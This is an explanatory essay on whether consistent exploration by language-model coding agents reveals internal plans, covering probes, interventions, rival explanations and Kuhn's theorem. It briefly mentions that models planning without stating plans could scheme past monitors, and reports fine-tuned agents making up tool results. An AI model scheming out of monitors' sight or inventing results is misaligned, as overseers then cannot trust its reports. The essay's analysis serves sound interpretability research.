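# Implicit planning in language-model agents: whether consistent exploration strategies reveal an internal plan

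## What a consistent exploration pattern is, and what an internal plan would be

Implicit planning is planning that takes place inside a language model's computation and does not appear in the text the model writes. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a language-model agent, software runs the model in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. People use such agents to fix bugs, search collections of documents and operate websites. The agents often explore in much the same way from one task to the next, even when nobody has given them a plan. This consistency could come from an internal plan, but a habit, an instruction in the surrounding software or the layout of the tasks could produce the same actions.

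### The agent loop and a running example

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the model's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds with a message and no tool call.

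Codex sends the whole history with every query, including the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form, and the server keeps no other record of the conversation. Anything that persists from the second action to the fifth must therefore be recoverable from that history. The agent has no separate place to store a plan, but one could still persist because the model computes over the same earlier text each time (or reuses a saved copy of that computation).

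Suppose a coding agent receives a series of bug reports from different projects. For each one, it lists the directory, searches the code for the text of the error message, reads a test file, and only then edits anything. *TrajMark* (2026), a paper on tracing the ownership of coding agents' records, sorts such agents' visible behaviour into a few recurring families: looking over directories, searching, reading files, consequential actions such as editing and running tests, and ending the run. Exploration, meaning actions that an agent takes to gain information about its environment, covers the first three families, which only read.

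A trace is the record of one run. Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, write it as a sequence (x₀, a₀, o₁), (x₁, a₁, o₂) and so on, where x is the history so far, a is the tool call the agent selects and o is what the environment returns. They built an agent that only reads code and ran it on six real repositories. They caution that a trace records what the agent did but does not, by itself, show why.

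### Two kinds of consistency

Suppose someone runs the agent ten times on the same bug report. Across-run consistency is how similar those runs are. Across-instance consistency is how similar the agent's exploration pattern is across different instances, meaning particular tasks or environments, such as ten different bug reports.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measures consistency across runs by comparing the sequences of tool names in each pair of runs. For each pair, Yagubyan counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. The score is the average over all pairs. For example, if one run goes list, search, read, edit and another goes list, read, search, edit, turning one into the other takes two substitutions, so the pair scores 1 − 2/4 =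 0.5. The score ignores the arguments passed to each tool, so an agent that searches for the error text in one run and for a function name in the next still scores 1 if it calls the same tools in the same order. Yagubyan therefore scored the arguments separately, and found that they varied more than the order did.

So whether an agent repeats "the same pattern" depends on how its runs are described. Almost any coding agent is consistent if the description is as coarse as "reads code, then edits it", since it is hard to repair code without reading some of it first.

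An agent can be consistent across runs but not across instances, or the reverse. For example, an agent might follow its usual four steps in all ten runs on a bug in a web server, but start by running the program and then read the change log in all ten runs on a bug in a graphics library. Its across-run consistency would be perfect and its across-instance consistency poor. Turning off the randomness in how the model picks its next token would push any agent towards perfect across-run consistency, whatever was going on inside it. Another agent might have an even chance, on every bug report, of starting with the directory listing or with an attempt to reproduce the failure. Two runs on the same report would often differ, but the agent's average profile would be the same on every report, so it would be statistically consistent across instances despite having little across-run consistency.

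Large collections of traces look something like this statistical case. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, summarised each of 111 agent set-ups by eight features of its behaviour, such as the share of actions it spent exploring. They then took a profile from one half of the code repositories and looked for its nearest match among the profiles from the other half. The match was the same set-up 85% of the time, against about 1% for guessing. They point out that some of this may come from differences in which tasks each set-up faced. They also cite earlier work in which repeated runs on one issue diverged substantially, so an agent can have a recognisable style without taking the same steps each time.

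An agent can be consistent in either sense without being competent. One that lists, searches, reads and then edits the wrong line for every bug report is as consistent as one that takes the same steps and fixes every bug.

### What would count as an internal plan

When the agent is about to list the directory, it has an internal plan if the computation behind that choice meets three conditions. First, the computation includes a representation of later steps or their outcomes, for instance that the agent will open a test file to find out what the code ought to return. Second, this representation exists before the agent takes those steps. Third, it influences the present step, so the agent would tend to act differently if the representation were different.

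The requirement of influence is mainly what distinguishes a plan from a forecast. A model trained on thousands of repair sessions may well encode, while listing a directory, that an edit will come later. If it lists the directory only because no listing has appeared yet, that encoding is a forecast with no influence on the action. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) apply a similar requirement in their tests for planning in text, where the representation of a coming word has to influence the words before it.

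Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it also evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. In the running example, an agent that recalled a memorised script, "list, search, read, edit", and worked through it would have an internal plan under the three conditions, because the script represents later steps and guides the present one. It would not be planning in Bush and colleagues' sense, because it never weighs one course of action against another. Evidence for an internal plan is therefore not enough to show that an agent deliberates.

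An internal plan also differs from three things that are easily mistaken for it. The first is a written plan, which is a plan in text, whether the agent or its instructions supply it. Codex, for example, has a built-in tool for recording and updating one. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, calling planning explicit if its representations are model outputs and implicit if they are part of the model's hidden activations. Reasoning that a company encrypts before returning it to the user is still text, so a plan inside it is a written plan, even if the user can see little or none of it. Writing a plan down also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents declare a plan and then act with nothing to enforce it. On three of the four benchmarks,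 fewer than half of the runs carried out the declared steps in order.

A routine is a learned habit of choosing each next step from the current situation, without representing later ones. One is easy to write for the running example. The agent lists the directory if the history contains no listing, searches for the error text if there is a listing but no search, reads the test file if the search has found one, and edits if the test file is already in the history. Each rule depends only on what has happened so far, and together they produce the four-step pattern on every bug report.

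A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has seen so far to probabilities for its next action, however the model implements that rule. Every agent has a policy, whether or not it plans. Showing that an agent's policy is stable describes its behaviour more exactly, but doesn't establish whether a plan or a routine produces it.

### Weaker uses of "implicit planning"

Engineering papers often use "implicit planning" for something that meets none of these conditions, or at least that nobody has checked against them. Sypherd and Belle (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, apply the phrase to agents that repeatedly work out the next step without producing a plan. They write that this approach relies on the idea that the model can maintain an internal plan and reveal its steps one at a time. Their paper surveys practice and reports no experiments, so the internal plan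 is an assumption. Oota and colleagues call their plain step-by-step agent an "implicit-planning baseline" in one place and a "no-planning" one in another, which suggests that they claim little by using the label.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, use "implicit planning" in yet another sense, for the conventions that a harness imposes turn by turn, such as when to stop exploring and start acting, and what order to make tool calls in. They argue that training a model inside one harness teaches it that harness's conventions. The running example's list-search-read-edit order is implicit planning by this definition, so there is nothing left to test.

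Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, come closer to the strong sense. Their agents are not language models but neural networks that learned by trial and error to forage in a simulated world. The agents explore in widening loops and later go straight back to food they have found. The researchers call this behaviour "planning-like". They also looked for evidence inside the network, by trying to predict from its numbers where the agent would be at later moments.

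### Hidden states, probes and interventions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Later computation uses these numbers, so the hidden states are the place to look for an internal plan, if the agent has one.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read specific information from hidden states. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use a very simple probe that multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, adds a constant for each possible answer and turns the totals into probabilities. For the coding agent, one could collect hidden states from the moment of the directory listing, label each with the file the agent later edited, train the probe on some runs and test it on others. A good score can mislead, because the probe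 may be computing the answer from other information in the hidden state. Bush and colleagues guard against this by training comparison probes on their agent's raw observations and measuring how much better the probes trained on hidden states perform.

Probe results are harder to interpret when an agent is very consistent. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model always produced the same token, a probe could probably predict its future output, even though the task requires no planning. Similarly, in the running example, a probe that predicts "edit" three steps ahead may have learned only that this agent always edits on the fourth step. A useful probe has to target something that varies from run to run, such as which file the agent will change.

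Even then, a probe shows only that information is present. To test whether the agent uses it, researchers can intervene on hidden states during a run and see whether behaviour changes. Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a different run. Steering, which Maar and colleagues rely on, adds to the hidden state a list of numbers that captures the difference between two situations. With the coding agent, a researcher could take the hidden state from a run that ended in an edit to the parser and insert it into a run that was heading towards an edit to the configuration file. If the agent then searched for something different, that would be evidence that a representation of the later edit influences the present step.

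Ma and Rui distinguish "planning-compatible" representations, which a probe can read, from "causally active" sites, which generation depends on. When they had models complete rhyming couplets, the largest model in each of three families carried readable information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but only one of the three relied on it there.

### The inference in dispute

The reasoning that leads from a stable pattern to a plan runs as follows.

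1. The agent's exploration pattern is stable from one instance to the next.
2. An internal plan would make the pattern stable.
3. So the agent probably has an internal plan.

The dispute is over whether the conclusion follows from the two premises. It does not follow deductively, because other things could also make the pattern stable. Yagubyan, for example, attributes the regular tool order to "procedural schemas" that models pick up in training, and there are several other candidates. With the word "probably", the argument is about odds, and its strength depends on how often a stable pattern would appear without a plan. By Bayes' rule, seeing the pattern multiplies the odds in favour of a plan by the probability of the pattern given a plan, divided by its probability given none. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of agents with plans and 90% of agents without plans would show the pattern.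 Seeing it would then raise the odds by a factor of about 1.06, so someone who started at 50% should move to about 51%. If only 10% of agents without plans would show it, the same person should move to above 90%.

Premise 2 is also weaker than it looks. A memorised script would make the pattern stable, but an agent that planned for each case should sometimes break the pattern, for example by skipping the search when the bug report already names the faulty line. If it searches anyway, on that report and every similar one, its consistency is slight evidence against that sort of planning.

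Whether an agent is following a routine or a plan matters for predicting what it will do. Both lead to the same four steps on familiar bug reports, but they may lead to different steps in a repository with no test files. An agent that planned to read the tests to learn what the code should do has a reason to try the documentation instead. An agent following a routine has only whatever habit the new situation triggers.

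It also affects how far people can trust what agents write about themselves. Developers and safety teams read an agent's stated reasoning partly to learn what drives it. If the agent writes that it will check the tests first to see the expected behaviour, that sentence may describe the cause of its next action, or it may just be text that usually comes before opening a test file. Hanna and Ameisen raise the more worrying possibility that a model that plans without stating its plan could scheme without alerting outside monitors.

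## Six explanations for a stable exploration pattern

An internal plan is one of six things that could make an agent's exploration stable. The others are a learned routine, the layout of the environment, the harness with its instructions and tools, the agent's transcript, and low randomness in how the model picks its next token.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared how long 19 coding agents read code before their first edit on the same 500 tasks. One agent edited at its very first step regardless of the size of the fix, while another consistently waited nine or ten steps. Each agent ran once per task, so this is across-instance consistency. Low randomness alone could not produce it, because low randomness only makes repeated runs on the same task agree. The other five explanations could all have contributed.

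### An internal plan

In the running example, the model plans from the bug report and whatever it knows about repairing software. Before it lists the directory, it represents some later steps: it will read a test to learn what the code should return, so it has to find the test, so it lists the directory and searches. Because the bug report stays in the history, the model can form the same plan again at each turn, and the steps stay in order.

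This easily explains across-run consistency. Across-instance consistency takes an extra assumption, since different bug reports could call for different plans. The agent may recall one memorised script every time, or it may make a new plan each time and keep reaching the same one because the bug reports are alike. In the second case, much of the consistency comes from the environment.

The pattern should break when a step loses its purpose. If the user asks only for the name of the faulty file after the agent has listed and searched the files, an agent that would have used the test to guide its edit can skip it. Renaming the tools shouldn't matter much if their descriptions still explain what they do. A memorised script would be less flexible, because it might represent the steps without the reasons for them.

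### A learned routine

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from text that includes many records of people repairing software. Developers then train it further through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate examples, and reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what succeeded. Any of these stages could teach it to search for the error text after listing a directory, without teaching it to represent the edit that comes later.

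Reinforcement learning also tends to narrow a model's behaviour. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives why in a simplified setting. Write π₀(τ) for the probability of a correct attempt τ before training and π₁(τ) for its probability afterwards. The gain is proportional to where the attempt started:

π₁(τ) − π₀(τ) ∝ π₀(τ)

Suppose an agent fixes a bug with a list-search-read-edit sequence 40% of the time and by reproducing the failure first 10% of the time, and both approaches always work. The list-search-read-edit sequence then gains four times as much probability, although it is no better.

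Experiments on mathematics problems fit this. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes models trained on worked solutions from several sources, each with its own format. During later reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the models shifted to one source's format within the first pass through the problems and suppressed the other formats. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the loss of variety spreads even to questions the model has not solved. If the same holds for agents, a habit rewarded on easy bug reports could also appear on hard ones where it has never been rewarded.

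A routine can also differ between types of task. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar notation. Working forwards suits calculating a result, and working backwards suits finding an unknown starting value. After training on examples that mixed the two at random, the model got only about 80% right because it often picked the unsuitable method. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and it reached at least 95% on longer puzzles. They saw no new method emerge. So a coding agent that lists the directory for bug reports but opens the documentation for feature requests may just be choosing between two habits.

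Those results are about mathematics, so applying them to the order of tool calls is an extrapolation. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about places using 12 tools, such as one that takes a phone number and returns a name. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning. They then swapped the inputs and outputs of some tools and documented the change. Both versions lost a lot of accuracy and often behaved as though the old order still applied. Before this training, the model was poor at the tasks, but the swap reduced its accuracy by only 8.5% of its original value. The fine-tuned version lost 28%. This is good evidence that the training instilled a fixed order.

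The fine-tuned version also behaved much as if it were following a plan. When a tool's output included a notice that the tool was obsolete and gave the name of a replacement, the agent tended to continue as if the call had worked and make up the result. Lv and colleagues describe this as forcing the continuation of a "pre-planned trajectory", but they were judging from behaviour. A routine that depended on which calls were in the history, but not on what they returned, would produce the same behaviour.

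In the running example, a routine should break when its cues change, for instance when the tools have unfamiliar names or the task no longer looks like the ones in training. The routine should stay mostly the same if the purpose changes but the cues don't.

### The environment

Sometimes there are few sensible ways to search. In Lv and colleagues' original set of tools, an agent that has a phone number and wants a location must first look up the name and then use it to find the location, because no tool takes a phone number and returns a location. Every agent that uses the tools successfully makes those two calls in that order, whether or not it represents the second call while making the first.

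The four steps of the running example are nearly as constrained. They have 24 possible orders, but the agent needs the search to find the test file and should read the file before editing. That leaves four orders, which differ only in where the directory listing goes. A listing after the edit is useless, so three remain. An agent that picked among these three at random would produce the usual pattern a third of the time.

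*Where to Search* (Song, 2025) gives a formal account of search within a set of allowed moves and tries it on a grid. Language models received a position and a target and chose the next square, moving up, down, left or right. In the five-by-five example shown, every move the models settled on brought them closer to the target. The environment determines the allowed moves, but the tendency to head for the target comes from the models. Moving only toward the target still leaves 7!/(3!·4!) = 35 shortest routes from the corner (0,0) to (3,4), so an agent that took the same one every time would be more consistent than the grid requires.

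If the environment explains the pattern, then changing the layout should change the pattern. To test this with coding agents, researchers could list the files in a different order, move the tests, or add several test files that match the error equally well. In document search, the layout includes the search engine's results, since two runs that retrieve the same pages have the same evidence when they make their next choice.

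### Instructions, tools and harness

The harness can fix the order of exploration. Agentless, a system for repairing code, narrows the search from file to function to line and then generates a patch, with no open-ended loop. More often the harness only suggests an order. Mehtiyev and Assunção point out that the instructions in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, tell the model to explore the code, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source, run the script again and consider edge cases. An agent that does this on every task may just be following its instructions.

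Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 64,380 coding runs for *Same Signal, Different Semantics*. Three of the models each appeared in six to eight harnesses, so differences between one model's runs could be attributed to the harness. The researchers found large differences in every feature of the agents' actions they measured.

The form of the tools also affects how consistently an agent explores. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, gave three models six interfaces that allowed roughly the same operations, and ran each combination ten times on 65 coding tasks. Adding a tool that accepts searches in plain English made all three models read more varied sets of files across repeated runs, even though the tool used ordinary text search underneath. Adding simple dedicated tools for searching, viewing and editing made success more repeatable. For the weakest model,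 the chance that nine attempts at a task would all succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. An agent can succeed repeatedly while exploring differently each time, so this increase doesn't show that exploration became more consistent.

The model still affects how an agent behaves. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) presents a method for identifying the model inside a coding agent from how the agent checks its work, recovers from failures and handles conflicts between a specification and its tests. But *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that each of three harnesses had a characteristic pattern of failures with both models it tested. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) argues that traces alone can't separate the model's effects from the harness's. If an agent's runs are short, its harness may be cutting them off, have good search rules, or just have a low limit on steps. Telling these explanations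 apart requires reading the harness's source code or swapping its parts.

In the running example, a pattern that comes from the harness should change when someone rewrites the instructions or replaces the search tool, but stay the same when the agent gets a different bug report.

### The agent's own transcript

A language model tends to continue patterns in the text it has just read, and in an agent much of that text is its own earlier output. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to produce new ones. They found that the model attended heavily to matching positions in its own earlier responses. For example, the tenth token of a new response drew disproportionately on tokens around the tenth position of previous ones. Attention to its earlier responses increased as the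 history grew, while attention to what the environment returned stayed fairly steady.

Attention patterns don't show what causes an action, so the effect of clearing the history is better evidence. With its full history, the model Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average across eight kinds of task. When Wan and colleagues periodically deleted all but the latest exchange, the average rose to 68.9, and the score in mazes rose from 39 to 83. Clearing also shortens the text, which might help for other reasons, but the result is hard to explain if keeping the history only helps the model.

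Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the copying more directly in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan compared the probability of a failing tool call before the attempt with its probability after the transcript recorded both the call and the error message. Among four candidate actions, the failed call's probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the call's wording alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect.

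Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *DeLoop*. They took 300 partial runs by Qwen3-8B and either kept or deleted the record of the latest completed call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Their model is larger, but I think a difference in set-up matters more.

Gumaan built each failing call by altering a correct one, so the models were unlikely to make it before they saw it. Chen and colleagues deleted a call that the agent had chosen itself, which restored the text that had led to that choice. When Gumaan let agents run freely, deleting failed attempts likewise made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. Agents therefore tend to copy the transcript's wording, but they also use its content to keep track of what they have already done.

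Imitation can strengthen a pattern but can't easily start one. On its first call for a new bug report, the coding agent has no earlier calls to copy, unless the harness carries over notes from previous tasks. The effect should show up later in a run, for example if the agent has found three files by text search and uses text search for the fourth when a better tool is available. A written plan is a special case. If the agent begins by writing "list, search, read the tests, then edit", those words are part of every later query, and the model may follow them without any further internal plan.

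### Low randomness in sampling

At each step a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the harness picks one. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the pick is. It turns each probability pᵢ into

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and as T approaches 0 the probability of the most likely option approaches 1. Suppose each action is a single token, and the coding agent starts by listing the directory with probability 0.6, reproducing the failure with probability 0.3 and reading the change log with probability 0.1. At T = 1, two runs begin the same way 46% of the time. At T = 0.2, the same model lists the directory first with a probability of about 0.97, and two runs begin the same way 94% of the time.

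Raising the temperature should break this kind of consistency. But training can concentrate probability on one action, just as a low temperature does. If reinforcement learning has already pushed the probability of listing first to 0.99, nearly all runs will start that way even at T = 1.

### What each explanation predicts

The table covers seven changes to the running example. The tool names, file order, temperature and kind of environment change before the run begins. The blocked route, the new goal and the deletion of the transcript come partway through. "Holds" means the agent keeps its four-step order, and † marks a cell where another explanation predicts the same result. The internal plan in the top row includes the reasons for its steps.

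| Explanation | Renamed tools | Reordered files | Blocked route | Changed goal | Removed transcript | Higher temperature | New kind of environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal plan | Holds † | Holds † | Finds a substitute † | Changes course † | Starts over † | Holds † | New order † |
| Learned routine | Makes errors | Holds † | Retries or moves on † | Carries on † | Starts over † | Holds † | Old order † |
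| Environment | Holds † | Opens different files | Finds a substitute † | Changes course † | Starts over † | Holds † | New order † |
| Instructions and harness | Holds † | Holds † | Retries or moves on † | Carries on † | Starts over † | Holds † | Old order † |
| Own transcript | Holds † | Holds † | Retries or moves on † | Carries on † | Order loosens | Runs differ, but each repeats itself | New order † |
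| Low randomness | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Starts over † | Runs diverge | No prediction |

No result in the table is unique to an internal plan. Reordering the files is the only test that can distinguish a plan from the environment as the explanation, and it works only if the agent's route depends on how the files are listed. An agent that chose a sensible next step each time, without representing any later ones, would also find a substitute for a missing test file and change course when the goal changed. Those two tests therefore count against a simple routine but don't establish a plan.

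Deleting the transcript barely distinguishes an agent that plans from one that follows a routine, because both lose their record of progress and start over. A better test would keep the facts the agent has found and remove the wording of its calls, as Gumaan did with failed calls.

Renaming tools can help show whether an agent follows a routine, but the results need careful interpretation. When Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool's name with a random identifier, accuracy fell from 82% to 60% for the fine-tuned agent but only from 91% to 88% for the agent trained with reinforcement learning. A routine therefore need not depend on tool names. *Live API-Bench* (2025) gave tools uninformative names, and three agents did worse on every dataset, slightly on one and severely on two others. These errors don't prove that the agents followed a routine, because names help an agent work out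 what a tool does, and a planner could also do worse without them.

The predictions for a learned routine also depend on the assumption that training covered only smooth runs. Lv and colleagues added disturbances to the fine-tuning examples, such as unexpected error messages followed by a sensible recovery. On the test where a tool directs the agent to a replacement, the ordinary fine-tuned agent lost 45% of its accuracy, and the agent trained with disturbances lost 5%. Agents can evidently learn from examples how to work around an obstacle, but the improvement alone doesn't show whether the training produced planning or a larger set of habits.

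### Combinations, and plans that have become routines

Several of these causes can act in a single run. The instructions might prompt the directory listing, a routine might produce the search, the layout might determine which test file the agent finds, and the transcript might lead the agent to search the same way again. Showing that the harness affects the order therefore does not rule out a plan.

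One cause can also override another. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model from the Nemotron family kept using familiar tool patterns in a harness that offered only a command line, apparently out of habits formed with tools it no longer had.

Instructions given during training can become routines that an agent follows without them. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a coding agent had access to written guidance during reinforcement learning and kept the gains after the guidance was removed. Removing the tools and automatic checks that had developed alongside the agent, however, lowered performance by up to 7.7 percentage points. The agent's final instructions would not show the guidance that had shaped its behaviour.

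Planning could similarly leave a routine behind. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train leading models inside a coding-agent loop, rewarding them for planning, executing and debugging over many turns. Suppose that early in this training, a model reasons that it should read the tests before editing because they show what the code should do. Runs in which it does so succeed more often, so training reinforces the whole sequence of actions. Eventually the model may list files, search and read without representing the edit. Pretraining text also includes the work of human programmers, whose planning might leave similar routines in the model. This is a conjecture that neither paper tests.

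A routine with this history would look purposeful because its order once served a purpose. It would differ from a current plan when that purpose no longer applies, for instance when a bug report warns that the tests are out of date.

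## What theory says action records can and cannot establish

Every result in the table of predictions could also occur without an internal plan. A theorem from game theory explains why, and it applies to any test that records only an agent's actions.

### Drawing a plan and choosing step by step

In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn compared two ways to act at random in a game with several moves. A player with a mixed strategy draws one complete plan at the start and follows it. A player with a behavioural strategy draws each move when it comes up, using probabilities that depend on what has happened so far. *Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, gives a version of Kuhn's theorem for players with perfect recall, who never forget their own earlier moves or what they knew when they made them. For these players, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that leads to each possible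 ending of the game with the same probability as the mixed strategy does. Only one sequence of moves leads to each ending, so the two strategies also produce any given sequence with the same probability.

Suppose an agent must search three rooms, A, B and C. One version of the agent randomly picks a whole route before it moves. The other starts with A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If it starts with A, it goes next to B with probability 5/7 or C with probability 2/7, and then to the remaining room. If it starts with B, it always goes to A and then C.

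| Route | Agent that draws a plan | Agent that chooses step by step |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.7 × 5/7 × 1 = 0.5 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.7 × 2/7 × 1 = 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 |

Nobody could distinguish these agents by their routes, even with a million traces of each. The agents are also equally consistent across runs, since two runs of either agent take the same route with probability 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.38.

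The general method for finding the stepwise probabilities is to keep only the plans that fit the history so far, then give each possible next action its share of their total probability. After A, the plans ABC and ACB remain, with a total probability of 0.7. ABC has a probability of 0.5, so B gets 0.5/0.7 = 5/7. Multiplying these fractions along a route gives the original probability of the plan that produces it, because the other terms cancel.

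The recipe also works for plans with conditions, such as "read the test if the search finds one, and otherwise open the documentation". If a blocked door counts as one of the things that can happen in the environment, some stepwise policy matches the planner's response to it too, so blocking a door can't distinguish the planner from every stepwise policy. An exploring agent may not know at the start which options exist. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends the result to players who are unaware of some possibilities, again provided they have perfect recall.

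Without perfect recall, the equivalence can fail. Suppose a planner visits rooms A and B in an order it picks beforehand by a fair coin flip. A stepwise agent that forgets which room it visited first cannot match this, because it must pick its second room with the same probabilities whatever the first one was. Unless it always uses the same order, it will sometimes enter one room twice. A harness that deletes old messages could put an agent in this position. If the agent then varied its order between runs and still never repeated a room, information about its first choice would have to persist somewhere other than the deleted messages, such as in a notes file or in the changes the agent had made to its surroundings.

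Kuhn's theorem shows only that some stepwise policy matches the agent's behavior. That policy might be an enormous table of probabilities that no realistic training would produce. So the theorem rules out proving from actions alone that an agent has a plan, but actions can still be evidence for or against one.

### What a transformer can carry from one step to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process each token using what they computed for earlier tokens. A transformer could be the planning agent in the three-room example only if it recorded its choice of route somewhere.

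Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, explain why. A transformer saves its intermediate results for each token in a store called the key-value cache. The tokens and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) completely determine those results. Randomness comes in only when the software samples the next token. In symbols, with W for the weights, x₁ to xₜ for the tokens so far and hₜ for the hidden states,

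hₜ = f(W, x₁, …, xₜ)

and the software draws xₜ₊₁ using probabilities computed from hₜ. Two runs with the same tokens therefore have the same hidden states.

Suppose the agent has just entered room A. The agent that drew a plan has already chosen either ABC or ACB, though its moves so far don't show which. A transformer has the same hidden states in every run where the text so far is identical. Those states can represent B as more likely than C to come next, but they can't already have selected B in some of these runs and C in others. The software makes that selection when it samples the next move.

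Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that the same limit applies to secrets. If two secrets both fit the public conversation and an agent has access only to that conversation, the probability of each reply is the same whichever secret the agent is supposed to hold. The agent therefore can't reliably reply correctly for both secrets when they call for different replies. Researchers have used guessing games to test whether deployed models privately commit to a secret.

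The limit still allows several kinds of internal plan. A model could re-form the same plan at every step. It could represent several possible continuations and how likely each one is. It could also settle on a plan because of a token it has just sampled, even a trivial one. If an agent lists a directory with `ls` in one run and `ls -la` in another, its hidden states differ from then on, and the two runs could in principle follow different plans. A record that kept only tool names would omit the difference between the two commands.

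Some sampled tokens may also be invisible to the observer. If an agent's private reasoning contains a randomly chosen route, such as "A, then C, then B", the agent can follow it for the rest of the run, and an observer who sees only the moves has the same problem as in the three-room example. The plan would then be written rather than internal, and whether it lasts depends on the software. Kocakir and Ugurdag cite OpenAI guidance in which the system discards reasoning after each turn of a conversation, but newer interfaces let developers keep it, and newer Claude models keep it by default. Codex also keeps it, so a plan written in its reasoning can persist. Baldelli and colleagues accept that keeping all hidden reasoning is enough, in principle, for an agent to hold a secret.

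In practice, identical tokens don't always produce identical numbers, because computers round their results and the rounding can depend on how many requests a server is processing together. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that gives varying server load as the main reason identical requests get different answers. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B with the temperature at zero and got 80 different responses. After it made the computation independent of the number of requests processed together, all 1,000 responses were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes runs repeatable even at higher temperatures by fixing the seed, the number that determines the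 random draws.

These rounding differences would be a poor place to store a plan, because they are tiny and may change if the server recomputes the history for the next action. Still, they require a researcher who wants two runs to start from exactly the same hidden states to control the server software as well as the text.

High consistency across runs isn't good evidence of a plan. Ten runs on one bug report start from the same tokens, so any plan the model computes before its first sampled token is the same in all ten, apart from rounding. If the runs then stay alike, the model's probabilities must be concentrated on particular actions at each step, which can happen whether or not the model represents later steps. An agent that gives its usual action a probability of 0.95 at each of four steps will follow its usual order in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of runs. Low consistency isn't good evidence against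 a plan either, because the model might represent two good routes, with sampling determining which one it follows.

Repeated runs are more informative when researchers use them to find out when an outcome becomes settled. In resampling, a researcher restarts a run many times from one fixed point. All the continuations begin from the same hidden states, so they can differ only because of later sampling or chance events in the environment. If half of them edit the parser and half edit the configuration file, the choice was not yet settled at the restart point. If nearly all edit the parser, something in the history had settled it, which could be a plan or an error message that names the parser.

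### How far a stable pattern should move someone

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a coding agent has an internal plan. They expect a stable exploration pattern from 90% of agents with plans and 80% of agents without them. By Bayes' rule, seeing the pattern should raise the probability of a plan only to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

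Now suppose that their test is instead an intervention on the hidden states that seem to represent the file the agent will edit later. If 80% of agents with plans would pass and 20% of the others would, a pass raises the probability from 0.3 to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Counting the stable pattern as well gives about 0.66, if the two results are independent given whether the agent has a plan.

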